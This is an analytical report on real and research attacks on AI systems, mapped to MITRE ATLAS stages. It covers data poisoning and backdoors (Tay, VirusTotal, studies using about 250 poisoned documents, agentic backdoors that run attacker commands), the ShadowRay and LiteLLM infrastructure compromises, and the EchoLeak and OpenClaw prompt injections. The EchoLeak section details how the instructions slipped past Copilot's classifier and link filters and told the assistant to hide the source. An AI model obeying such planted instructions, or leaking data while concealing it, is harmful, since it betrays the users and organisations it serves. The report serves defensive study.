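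Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a specific vulnerability in Tay but did not explain what the vulnerability was. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay learned the phrases it repeated. Such learning would explain the later tweets, but a bot's original training data or the message it is answering can also lead it to write something offensive. Although the abusive tweets are well documented, the Persistence step depends on an inference about how Tay worked.

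### VirusTotal

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. They all had the same compile time and contained equivalent text, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers found that someone had used a publicly available program to turn one file into many variants.

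MITRE writes in its summary that the variants did not always run, but in its description of the last step that most of them didn't. Even so, several antivirus vendors began to classify them as members of the ransomware family. Developers use such labels to train other detectors, so an error can spread.

The attacker could finish AI Attack Staging before any contact with the victim, using only a ransomware sample and the rewriting program. Skylight Cyber's team, by contrast, had needed a copy of Cylance's product to find out which text to add to a file. The VirusTotal sequence also has no AI Model Access step, because an attacker who poisons data needs access only to the data and can get it before the developer starts training the model.

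MITRE's definition of AI Attack Staging includes poisoning the target model, so an analyst could also put the last step there. That choice would fit an attacker who planned to exploit the corrupted detectors later. The Tay case has no Staging step, although a coordinated attack presumably involved some planning.

### Persistence in data and models

An intruder on an ordinary computer might persist by leaving a hidden program that runs at startup or by creating a spare account. The defender can delete the program, close the account and change the passwords.

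Blocking the abusive accounts or restarting the bot would not have repaired Tay, because the accounts' messages would have stayed in the training data and the bot would have loaded the same model. The owner of a poisoned model has to find the bad examples and retrain without them, or restore a version from before the attack. If the bad examples stay in the dataset, the next model trained on it may learn from them too.

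The attackers also got less control than an intruder gets from a hidden program, because they could not send commands through the altered data. A backdoor, which is a learned response to a trigger such as a particular phrase, gives an attacker more control. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes this kind of poisoning, but MITRE's accounts of Tay and VirusTotal mention no trigger. An attacker can also change an AI agent's behaviour persistently without any training, by adding instructions to its memory, as MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* explains.

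### Why VirusTotal ends without Impact

The VirusTotal sequence stops at Persistence because MITRE's entry records no harm after that point. McAfee observed the uploads and the vendors' labels. MITRE also says that the variants poisoned the dataset used by "the ML model(s)", but doesn't name a model or report a test of one.

The labels alone don't prove that any detector had learned something new. The variants kept much of the original's code, so an existing detector might have recognised them. The labels may not even have been mistakes, since a cautious vendor might still want to flag a broken copy of ransomware that can't lock anyone's files.

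To show that poisoning had occurred, someone would have to train one detector with the variants and one without, then compare them. Impact would require evidence of harm, such as harmless programs that a detector blocked or real ransomware that it missed. A detector might learn to recognise traces of the rewriting program and then flag harmless files with the same traces. MITRE's entry contains no such evidence. It also has no references and lists the attacker as unknown, so the motive is unknown too.

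AVID (2023) classifies the case as "Ingest Poisoning" at the data-preparation stage and names VirusTotal as the affected system. Any damage would have appeared later, in other companies' detectors.

### Share or number of poisoned examples

Suppose a training set contains *n* clean examples and *k* poisoned ones. The poisoned share is

*p* = *k* / (*n* + *k*).

If an attack needs to poison a certain share of the training data (*p*), the number of poisoned examples (*k*) has to grow with the size of the training set (*n*), so a large training set protects the model. If the attack needs only a certain number of poisoned examples, adding clean data lowers *p* but doesn't help the defender. MITRE gives neither *k* nor *p* for Tay or VirusTotal, so we can't tell from those cases whether the number or the share matters more.

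Earlier research on poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, usually assumed that the attacker controlled a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls the study the largest on data poisoning to date.

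The team trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. Poisoned documents contained 1,680 tokens on average. The table shows what share of the training data 250 poisoned documents make up, and how many an attacker would need to reach 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
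| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

### What 250 documents did

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues used 100, 250 or 500 of these documents, scattered at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

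They measured gibberish by perplexity. If a language model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p₁*, …, *p_T*, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *pₜ* ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, no attack succeeded. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection.

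The researchers found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to implant a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. The model needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples it processes each time it adjusts its parameters. The researchers suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate adjustments.

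Researchers used fine-tuning, a shorter phase of training on selected examples, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

Anthropic limits the pretraining result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, and they left open whether more complex behaviour would require more examples. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later phases that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

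### More harmful backdoors

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues took up the first two of these questions. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. The trigger was either text that could occur naturally in the victim's request or a rare string that the attacker had to plant where the agent would read it. The table gives the share of prompts on which the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

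| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Planted rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the backdoor. These results come from documents that stated the attacker's rule as fact in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent worked much less well, reaching only 3.2% in the largest model with the natural trigger.

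At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the planted string in the largest model, and the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run, and a run with 20 times as many documents gave only 0.8%, so the figures are rough. They still show that the 250-document figure does not apply to every backdoor. The 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250, but their effect was far weaker.

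*SilentCall* (2026) tests a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model's use of software tools, across 161 fine-tuning runs. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. The number needed therefore seems to depend on the planted behaviour and the training method, even where it doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

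### When clean data helps the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German words. Each request for a list included the same first name, which served as the trigger. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, whose requests contained a different name or no name, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that contained the trigger name and for none of the others.

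They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the strength of the behaviour is

*y* = *a* · task + *b* · trigger,

where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for numbers and "trigger" is 1 if it contains the name. Every poisoned example has both, so training fixes only the sum *a* + *b*, and the model tends to attribute the behaviour to the task. Clean examples have the task without the behaviour, which pushes *a* towards zero and leaves *b* to account for the German. The test questions contained the name but did not ask for numbers, so only *b* mattered.

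With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was. A defender who tested a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore miss the backdoor. The attacker still needs enough poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with 20,000 clean examples, 600 poisoned ones produced the unwanted behaviour in 77.3% of one model's responses. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, the rate was 7.7%.

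*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a different explanation for why large training sets give so little protection. In its simplified model, an attacker needs a stronger trigger when the poisoned share *p* is lower. The required strength grows as *p*^(−1/2) if the network can't adapt its internal features to the trigger, but only as *p*^(−1/4) if it can. Between Souly's smallest and largest models, *p* fell about 22-fold, so the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong without this adaptation and 2.2 times as strong with it. This explains why dilution helps the defender so little, but not why it made no visible difference in Souly's experiments.

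The share of poisoned data matters more when the damage needs no trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that random poisoning raised language models' perplexity on clean text by a relative amount of roughly *C* · *p*^*a*, where *p* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. Tay's attackers wanted to change its replies to everyone, so their share of its conversations probably mattered too. Adding polite users might therefore have protected Tay better than adding clean documents protects a model from a backdoor.

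### Getting the documents into the training data

VirusTotal accepted the altered ransomware from anyone who uploaded it, but an attacker who posts text online can't be sure that a developer will train a model on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely this is for comments on public web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they added the comments to saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the software that developers use to prepare training data.

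They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters. The overall chance is the product:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. No one has shown that 250 comments that short would be enough to create a backdoor.

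Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison of the kind Souly used but left about two-thirds of the false claims. Hu's documents might survive rewriting better than gibberish because they state the attacker's rule in ordinary prose.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu's backdoors, by contrast, were stronger in larger models after clean post-training. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning examples can correct a general preference but are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to remove the model's response to it.

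## Attacks on the servers around the model: ShadowRay and AI gateways

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had spent at least seven months taking over servers that ran Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and called it the first known case of attackers exploiting a flaw in AI infrastructure to reach running AI workloads. MITRE lists it as an incident (AML.CS0023). The attackers wanted the servers and the passwords and keys stored on them, whereas Tay's attackers had wanted to change how a chatbot behaved. No published account shows the ShadowRay attackers deceiving or altering a model.

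### A flaw that the maintainers disputed

A large model may not fit in one machine's memory, so developers connect many machines into a cluster. They can use software called Ray to divide the work among them. Ray runs any program that a user submits through its Jobs API. The API did not check who was submitting the program, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run programs on the cluster.

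In late 2023, researchers reported five security flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, the missing check (CVE-2023-48022). It argued that Ray is meant to run whatever code a user submits, and that the documentation tells users to keep Ray on a trusted network and enforce security outside it. Anyscale planned to add an authorisation feature later, but said the change was complex and might break existing software.

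That argument holds for a cluster behind a firewall, where outsiders can't reach the interface. But Oligo found that common set-up templates, and Ray's official guide for one popular platform, made the control page accept connections from any network. A user who followed the instructions could put a cluster on the open internet without realising it. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the flaw or the Jobs API.

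The dispute also made the flaw harder to notice. It had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but many scanning tools ignore flaws marked as disputed, and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list it at the time. GitLab's advisory database entry for the flaw still includes Anyscale's objection. It also links to Ray documentation on token authentication, so Ray now appears to offer a way to check who is connecting.

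### What the attackers did with the Ray servers

The attackers sent jobs that made a server contact an address they were watching, so they could tell whether it had run their command. They then opened reverse shells (connections from the victim's machine that let an attacker type commands on it) and downloaded cryptocurrency miners. The oldest reverse shell Oligo found dates from 5 September 2023, before researchers made the flaw public. Oligo could reconstruct much of this because Ray kept a history of the jobs.

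It is harder to establish what the attackers stole. The job history shows that they copied password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. The servers also held database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and keys for accounts with OpenAI, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. For most of these, Oligo describes what an attacker could do with them but gives no example of their use. MITRE's case study likewise says repeatedly that adversaries "could" collect or use what was on the servers.

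The mining is better documented. A mining computer does huge numbers of calculations in return for small payments in cryptocurrency, and AI clusters often contain GPUs, expensive processors that do such work quickly. Someone who rents a machine makes a profit only if mining earns more than the rent, but an attacker on a stolen machine profits from any earnings, because the owner pays for the machine. The owner can therefore lose far more than the attacker gains.

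Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost $1 billion. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sum as the cost to users of hijacked machines and computing time. The most expensive machine in Oligo's report cost $858,480 a year to rent, so $1 billion would pay for about 1,165 of them for a year. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, but it did not show that all the machines were that expensive or that the attackers used them all year. The figure is a rough value for what the attackers could have reached and gives little indication of what they earned.

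### The campaign's return in 2025

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported on 18 November 2025 that attackers were exploiting the same flaw again. The two Oligo researchers had noticed the new campaign early that month, but thought it might have started in September 2024. When the report came out, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare this with a few thousand during the first campaign, but elsewhere call it a tenfold increase, which would imply an earlier total of about 20,000. The count includes honeypots (decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers) and servers that nobody had attacked, so it measures the opportunity for attackers better than the damage.

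The new attackers made more use of Ray's own features. When a job failed, they read Ray's error messages and corrected their program. They used Ray's scheduler, which normally distributes AI work, to start their software on every machine in a cluster. Compromised clusters then searched the internet for other open Ray servers, so the attack spread from victim to victim.

The attackers also tried to keep control of the machines. A scheduled task downloaded the latest version of their software from a GitLab account every 15 minutes. They named the mining programs after ordinary system processes and claimed only 60% of a cluster's processors so that the owner's work could continue. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a hidden program was using 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. The attackers also shut down rival miners, because several groups were competing for the same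 machines.

GitLab removed the account on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account within two hours. Closing the accounts interrupted the supply of new software but left the Ray servers open.

Besides mining cryptocurrency, the attackers took passwords that gave full control of a company's production database, and used some clusters to run a tool for overloading other people's websites. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say attackers could have stolen such models, but don't report any such theft.

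Lumelsky and Elbaz at first believed that newcomers were behind the second campaign, but in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (August 2026) they attributed it to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for tampering with open-source software. Their strongest evidence is a network address that received connections from hijacked Ray clusters and was also used to log in to the GitLab accounts holding the attackers' programs. They trace related activity under other names back to 2020, but can't tell whether the same people changed their name or several groups worked together. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* reports the arrest of two alleged TeamPCP members in Australia.

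### What an AI gateway holds

Companies that use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually pay by use. The provider gives each customer a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill. Anyone with the key can use the model at the customer's expense.

Suppose a company has 20 applications that use models from three providers. If every application connects directly, the company may have to keep up to 60 copies of its keys in different places. A gateway is a single program that receives the applications' requests, adds the right provider key to each and passes it on. The company keeps its three provider keys in the gateway and gives each application a virtual key that works only there. It can limit spending on each virtual key and cancel one without disturbing the other applications.

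This arrangement is safer as long as the gateway is secure. An attacker who breaks into one of the 20 applications gets a single virtual key with a limit, but one who breaks into the gateway can get all three provider keys, the virtual keys, the password to the gateway's database and the master key that controls the gateway.

### The attack on a LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. On 26 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. Microsoft thinks the attackers probably combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections to tools. The other, in a software component called Starlette, could let an outsider bypass the login.

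Microsoft divides what followed into six stages. First, the attackers read the settings the gateway had received at startup, picked out the keys and passwords, and sent them to their own server. They had three ways to send the data, in case the company's network blocked one. Next, they downloaded a program and disguised it as a system service. They examined the server and looked for other people's mining software, then removed the rivals' scheduled tasks and prepared the processor for their own miner.

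In the fifth stage, the attackers used the database password from the first stage to open the gateway's database and copy records that could contain provider keys and virtual keys. Finally, to keep their access, they added their own login key to an account on the server and marked files to make them harder to delete. If the company had replaced every stolen provider key without cleaning the server, the attackers could have returned and stolen the new ones.

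The same account covers attacks on two other programs, RAGFlow and Kestra.

| | LiteLLM | RAGFlow | Kestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Passes requests to model providers | Finds passages in documents for a model to use in its answers | Runs automated series of tasks |
| Way in | Probably two flaws in combination | Open application, exact flaw unknown | Probably a flaw that bypassed the login |
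| Secrets targeted | Keys in the gateway's settings and database | New provider keys, as users entered them | Secrets in the settings of other programs on the same server |
| Mining | Yes | None seen | Yes |

The RAGFlow attackers changed the application to send them a copy of each provider key that a user added. The usual response to a stolen key is to replace it, but the attackers would also have received any replacement the user added to RAGFlow. The Kestra attack was more like ShadowRay, because Kestra exists to run tasks and the attackers gave it a malicious one.

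Microsoft summarises all three attacks as combining key theft, lasting access and making money from computing power. That summary is too broad for RAGFlow, where Microsoft saw no mining. Microsoft also describes only one compromise of each product, so the three cases can't show how common such attacks are. The security company Wiz ran honeypots for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Those attacks included key theft and mining, but decoys can't show how many real companies lost keys.

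### Stolen access to models

Keeping a gateway off the internet doesn't protect its keys from every attack. In March 2026, TeamPCP published two malicious releases of LiteLLM in the public library from which Python programmers install software. The releases stole credentials from cloud and AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers didn't need to find an open gateway, because the victims installed the malicious software themselves. Microsoft does not name TeamPCP in its account of the later attack.

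An attacker can also get a key through the model. In the MathGPT case, the attacker used prompt injection to make the website print its settings, which included its key for OpenAI's GPT-3. MITRE notes that the attacker could have used up the site's budget. On the LiteLLM server, the attackers got the same kind of secret without sending the model any instructions.

Neither Microsoft nor Oligo says how many model keys the attackers stole or what they did with them. The attackers could plausibly have sold the keys, because the proxy services behind the distillation campaigns already resell access to Claude. A stolen company key would be useful to such a service, since the account is genuine and the company pays the bill. But no one has traced keys from the LiteLLM or Ray servers to a reseller.

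ATLAS distinguishes this kind of misuse from Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker deliberately sends a victim's AI service so much work that its costs rise. In resource hijacking, the attacker uses the resources for their own purposes, according to insidejob's *Cost Harvesting*, a copy of the ATLAS entry. Mining is resource hijacking, and so is running someone else's model with a stolen key. Both hijacking and Cost Harvesting may leave the victim with a large bill, but a hijacker has a reason to keep the bill low enough to escape notice.

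### The two attacks as stage sequences

MITRE's current file has seven steps for ShadowRay. Microsoft published its account of LiteLLM after the July 2026 release of ATLAS. The account lists the techniques by ATT&CK tactic without putting them in order, so the right-hand column matches tactics to the attackers' way in and the six stages Microsoft describes.

| Step | ShadowRay, 2023–24 | LiteLLM gateway, 2026 |
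|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance: looked for open Ray servers | Initial Access: exploited the open gateway |
| 2 | Initial Access: submitted jobs | Credential Access, Exfiltration: read the keys and sent them out |
| 3 | Collection: could gather models and data | Execution, Defense Evasion: ran a disguised program |
| 4 | Credential Access: could gather keys and passwords | Discovery: examined the server |
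| 5 | Exfiltration: could send these out | Impact: prepared to mine and removed rivals |
| 6 | Initial Access: could replace the victim's models using a Hugging Face key | Collection, Exfiltration: copied the database records |
| 7 | Impact: mined cryptocurrency and could drain accounts | Persistence, Command and Control, Defense Evasion: kept access and hid |

AI Attack Staging appears in neither column. The attackers trained no proxy model and crafted no inputs because their goals didn't depend on a model's decision. AI Model Access is also missing, but it would be the next step if someone used a stolen key to query a model. In Microsoft's exercise against its own Azure service, the intruders did take a model file so that they could mislead the running model.

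Step 6 of ShadowRay comes closest to an attack on a model. An attacker with a Hugging Face key could replace a company's model with a malicious one, and anyone who downloaded it would become a new victim. This is why MITRE codes the step as a second Initial Access. Oligo raised this possibility but did not see it happen.

The LiteLLM attackers started mining before they had finished stealing keys. In the Azure exercise, Impact had to come last because it depended on all the earlier stages. But keys and processors are valuable separately, so the LiteLLM attackers could profit from the processors while still collecting keys. A defender who finds a miner on a gateway therefore can't assume that the keys are safe.

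### Whether such cases belong in ATLAS

ATT&CK can describe both attacks without ATLAS. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an ATT&CK entry, maps the first campaign to ten techniques, and Microsoft uses only ATT&CK for the LiteLLM gateway. (Microsoft's table still lists Defense Evasion as a single tactic.) The methods aren't specific to AI. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that TeamPCP had attacked ordinary databases and web software in much the same way. If ATLAS includes every intrusion into a server that happens to run AI, readers may think attackers deceive models more often than they do.

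Foundjem and colleagues provide some support for this view. They compare traditional threats, whose goals include stealing data and gaining unauthorised access, with threats specific to machine learning, whose goals include causing wrong outputs and extracting models. By that comparison, ShadowRay as documented is a traditional attack. But they also count access keys, computing clusters and gateways among the assets of a machine-learning system, which is a reason to keep the case in ATLAS.

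Colter and colleagues, who added ShadowRay to ATLAS in September 2024, take the same broad view of what needs protecting, writing that AI systems are open both to traditional flaws and to attacks that exploit features specific to AI. Oligo observed that the people who run Ray are often AI specialists rather than security experts, so they may be more likely to see a warning in a catalogue about AI.

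MITRE's two entries for the campaign also preserve different information.

| | ATT&CK entry | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| Raising privileges on a machine | Yes | No |
| Hiding code from detection | Yes | No |
| Mining | Compute Hijacking | Financial harm |
| Theft of models and training data | Only as "sensitive data" | Possible |
| Keys for OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Yes |
| Replacing the victim's models | No | Possible |

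The ATT&CK entry is more useful to a security team looking for the intruders. The ATLAS entry is more useful to a company deciding what to check afterwards, because it shows that the company's models and its accounts with model providers may also be at risk. An ordinary weakness can endanger a model even if the first intruder only wants to mine cryptocurrency. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 container registries, which store packaged software, exposed to the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders change their contents. Trend Micro also found 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited.

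Keeping the case in both catalogues therefore makes sense, but anyone using ATLAS to count attacks on models has to leave some cases out. Leaving out every case without AI Attack Staging would wrongly exclude the Shanghai tax fraud, in which the fraudsters deceived a face check. Leaving out only the cases with neither AI tactic would still exclude one in which a web page gave hidden instructions to Microsoft's Bing Chat (AML.CS0020). The count has to be based on the techniques, which show whether the attacker did anything to a model.

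## Hidden instructions to AI agents: Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenClaw

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider obtain confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. It carried out the attacker's instructions using the access it already had, so the attacker did not have to break in first, unlike in the attacks on the Ray and LiteLLM servers.

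### Several stages in one message

A conventional program usually keeps its instructions apart from its data. A mail program can display a message containing the word "delete" without deleting anything. A language model has no such separation. It receives its operator's instructions *s*, the user's request *u* and any retrieved text *r* as one sequence of tokens, and chooses each token of its answer from the probabilities

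*p*(*yₜ* | *s*, *u*, *r*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*).

Any token in *r* can influence the answer, just as a token in *s* can. Developers can mark where *r* begins and train the model to treat it only as information, but the markers are tokens too, and the model sometimes follows instructions in *r* anyway. Anyone who can write part of *r* can therefore try to instruct the model, which is called indirect prompt injection. Databases are vulnerable to a similar attack, but developers can largely prevent it by checking that each input has the expected format. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that ordinary language has no fixed format to check.

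If the model can only write answers, an injection can mislead the user. An agent can also search a mailbox, run commands or open web addresses, so an injection can let the attacker do all of these through the agent.

Suppose an agent reads its user's mail and can open web addresses. An attacker gains Initial Access when their email enters the model's input, and Execution when the agent follows the instructions in it. If the instructions say which file to find and where to send it, the same email also leads to Collection and Exfiltration. The LiteLLM attackers examined the server before deciding what to do next, but someone who attacks by email usually has to decide in advance and can't correct an instruction that the agent misunderstands.

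### How EchoLeak worked

Only the organisation's staff could query Copilot, but the attacker could send an employee an email. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Aim's researchers made their email look like ordinary business correspondence so that the search was likely to pick it up. If the employee then asked about something confidential, the model received the attacker's email together with the internal documents.

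The instructions in the email made Copilot write a web address that contained the most sensitive details it had found. Opening a web address sends its text to the server it points to, so the attacker could obtain the details by getting the address opened. To do that, the attacker had to overcome four obstacles.

| Obstacle | How the researchers got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot | They worded the email as a request to its human reader |
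| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | They had Copilot write the link in a less common format that the filter missed |
| The employee might not click on the link | They used an image instead, which the software loaded automatically |
| Images could load only from approved addresses | They sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses |

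The researchers also instructed Copilot not to mention the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, an employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", but the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email, and the attacker could not choose when that happened. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An attack using that flaw also began with an email and hid inbox data in a link, but the user had to click the link.

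Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to actually steal data from a production AI system. In a lower-numbered ATLAS case (AML.CS0021), a researcher's web page made ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's conversation, and the image loaded automatically, as in EchoLeak. That attack required the victim to have ChatGPT open the page, and the researcher got only the conversation, whereas EchoLeak could expose an employer's internal files to anyone who knew an employee's email address.

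### EchoLeak as a stage sequence

MITRE added EchoLeak to ATLAS in mid-2026, about a year after the disclosure, and divides it into twelve steps (AML.CS0059).

| Step | Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Resource Development | The researchers wrote the instructions and the email around them, and set up a server |
| 4 | Initial Access | They sent the email |
| 5 | Defense Evasion | The harmless wording avoided suspicion |
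| 6 | Persistence | The email entered the collection that Copilot searches |
| 7 | Execution | Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions |
| 8 | Collection | Copilot gathered confidential data |
| 9 | Defense Evasion | Copilot used the link format that the filter missed and left out the source |
| 10–11 | Exfiltration | The image request carried the data out through Teams |
| 12 | Impact | The disclosure could harm the organisation |

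The researchers acted only in the first four steps. Step 5 describes a property of the email they had already sent, and the remaining steps result from what Microsoft's software did with it. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how much work an attacker does or how long an attack takes. The ShadowRay campaign, for example, lasted at least seven months but has only seven steps.

### Severity, fix and use

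Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 10, where scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the same score in its entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, one class lower.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a real victim. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment from three days after the disclosure, in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none".

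Because Microsoft runs the service, it was well placed to look for attacks. Victims would have seen only an image that failed to load, so the lack of customer reports adds little to Microsoft's statement.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, originally called ClawdBot, is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can run commands, read files and fetch web pages. Users can extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people publish. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks that had come to light within ten days. The stage sequences in the table come from the July 2026 ATLAS file.

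| Date and case | Entry point | Stage sequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January, AML.CS0048 | Control pages open to the internet | Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Credential Access, Execution, Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Exfiltration, Impact | The researcher read stored keys and gained full rights inside the agent's container |
| 26 January, AML.CS0049 | A skill in a public registry | Resource Development (4 steps), Defense Evasion, Initial Access, Persistence, Execution (2), Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation, Impact | An agent contacted the researcher's server, and the user saw a warning |
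| 1 February, AML.CS0050 | A link that the user clicked | Resource Development (2), Execution, Credential Access, Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation, Execution | The researchers could run commands on the user's computer |
| 3 February, AML.CS0051 | A web page that the agent summarised | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Discovery (2), Resource Development (4), Defense Evasion, Initial Access, Execution, Defense Evasion, Execution, Persistence, Execution, Persistence, Command and Control, Impact | The researchers could keep sending the agent new commands |

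**The control pages.** PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* names Jamieson O'Reilly as the researcher who found hundreds of control pages with a search engine for internet-connected devices. A configuration error let O'Reilly into pages that should have required a login. The agents' settings contained unencrypted keys for Anthropic's models and for messaging services such as Slack and Telegram. O'Reilly could also type requests to an agent, which revealed more secrets and ran commands with full rights. In the last three steps of MITRE's sequence, O'Reilly could have altered the chat history, copied private conversations and impersonated the owner, but MITRE doesn't report that any of this happened.

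MITRE codes O'Reilly's typed requests as *indirect* prompt injection, although its description says that the researcher prompted the agent directly. This is probably a mistake, and anyone who uses the codes to compare direct and indirect injection would misclassify this case.

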